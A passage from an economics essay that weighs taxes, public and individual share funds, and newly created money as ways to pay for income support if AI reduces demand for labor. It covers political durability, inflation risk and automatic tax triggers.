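Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic, because rich countries already support many people whose labor is in little demand, including the elderly and disabled. They argue that such support can last because wealthy people who cheat on their taxes face a legal system that other taxpayers fund. But retirees are an imperfect precedent. Dynan and colleagues observe that Americans see Social Security as something people have earned by working, which protects it politically. People who had never had a job couldn't make that claim, although they could still vote.

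Ownership depends on politics too, because a government that can cancel checks may also be able to confiscate shares. A public fund doesn't guarantee payments either, and Alaska cut its payments in 2016. Individual accounts are probably safer, since to seize them a government would have to take property from millions of people. Payments in new money seem the least secure, because inflation can reduce their value without any decision to cut them, as it did in Iran.

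### What new money still adds

A new tax or fund takes time to set up. In 2020 the US sent checks within weeks, long before it could have designed and collected a new tax. The Treasury borrowed the money, so a government can act quickly without creating money. In an emergency, new money has an advantage over borrowing mainly if investors won't lend on reasonable terms, or if interest rates are near zero and people would spend more knowing that the government doesn't plan to withdraw the money.

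New money could also cover payments until a permanent tax begins. Suppose the government paid out 20% of GDP a year for two years before collecting the tax, and funded the payments with reserves that earned 4% interest. After two years, the interest would cost about 1.6% of GDP a year, which the government could probably afford. Inflation would be a bigger problem, since even the much smaller American pandemic checks seem to have added to it. The payments would therefore have to be much smaller unless many machines were idle.

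New money can also support demand in a slump, and Dynan and colleagues warn that AI could keep demand weak for longer than an ordinary recession does. New money would help for as long as the owners kept saving their gains. A tax on the income they would otherwise save could also support demand, without leaving them a growing stock of money to spend later.

Congress could pass the tax before the government sends the first check and have it start automatically, so lawmakers wouldn't have to vote for it after people had come to rely on the checks. Dynan and colleagues suggest a similar trigger for public share purchases, which would begin when capital's share of income passed a set level. The tax could start at the same point, or when inflation showed that the slump was over.
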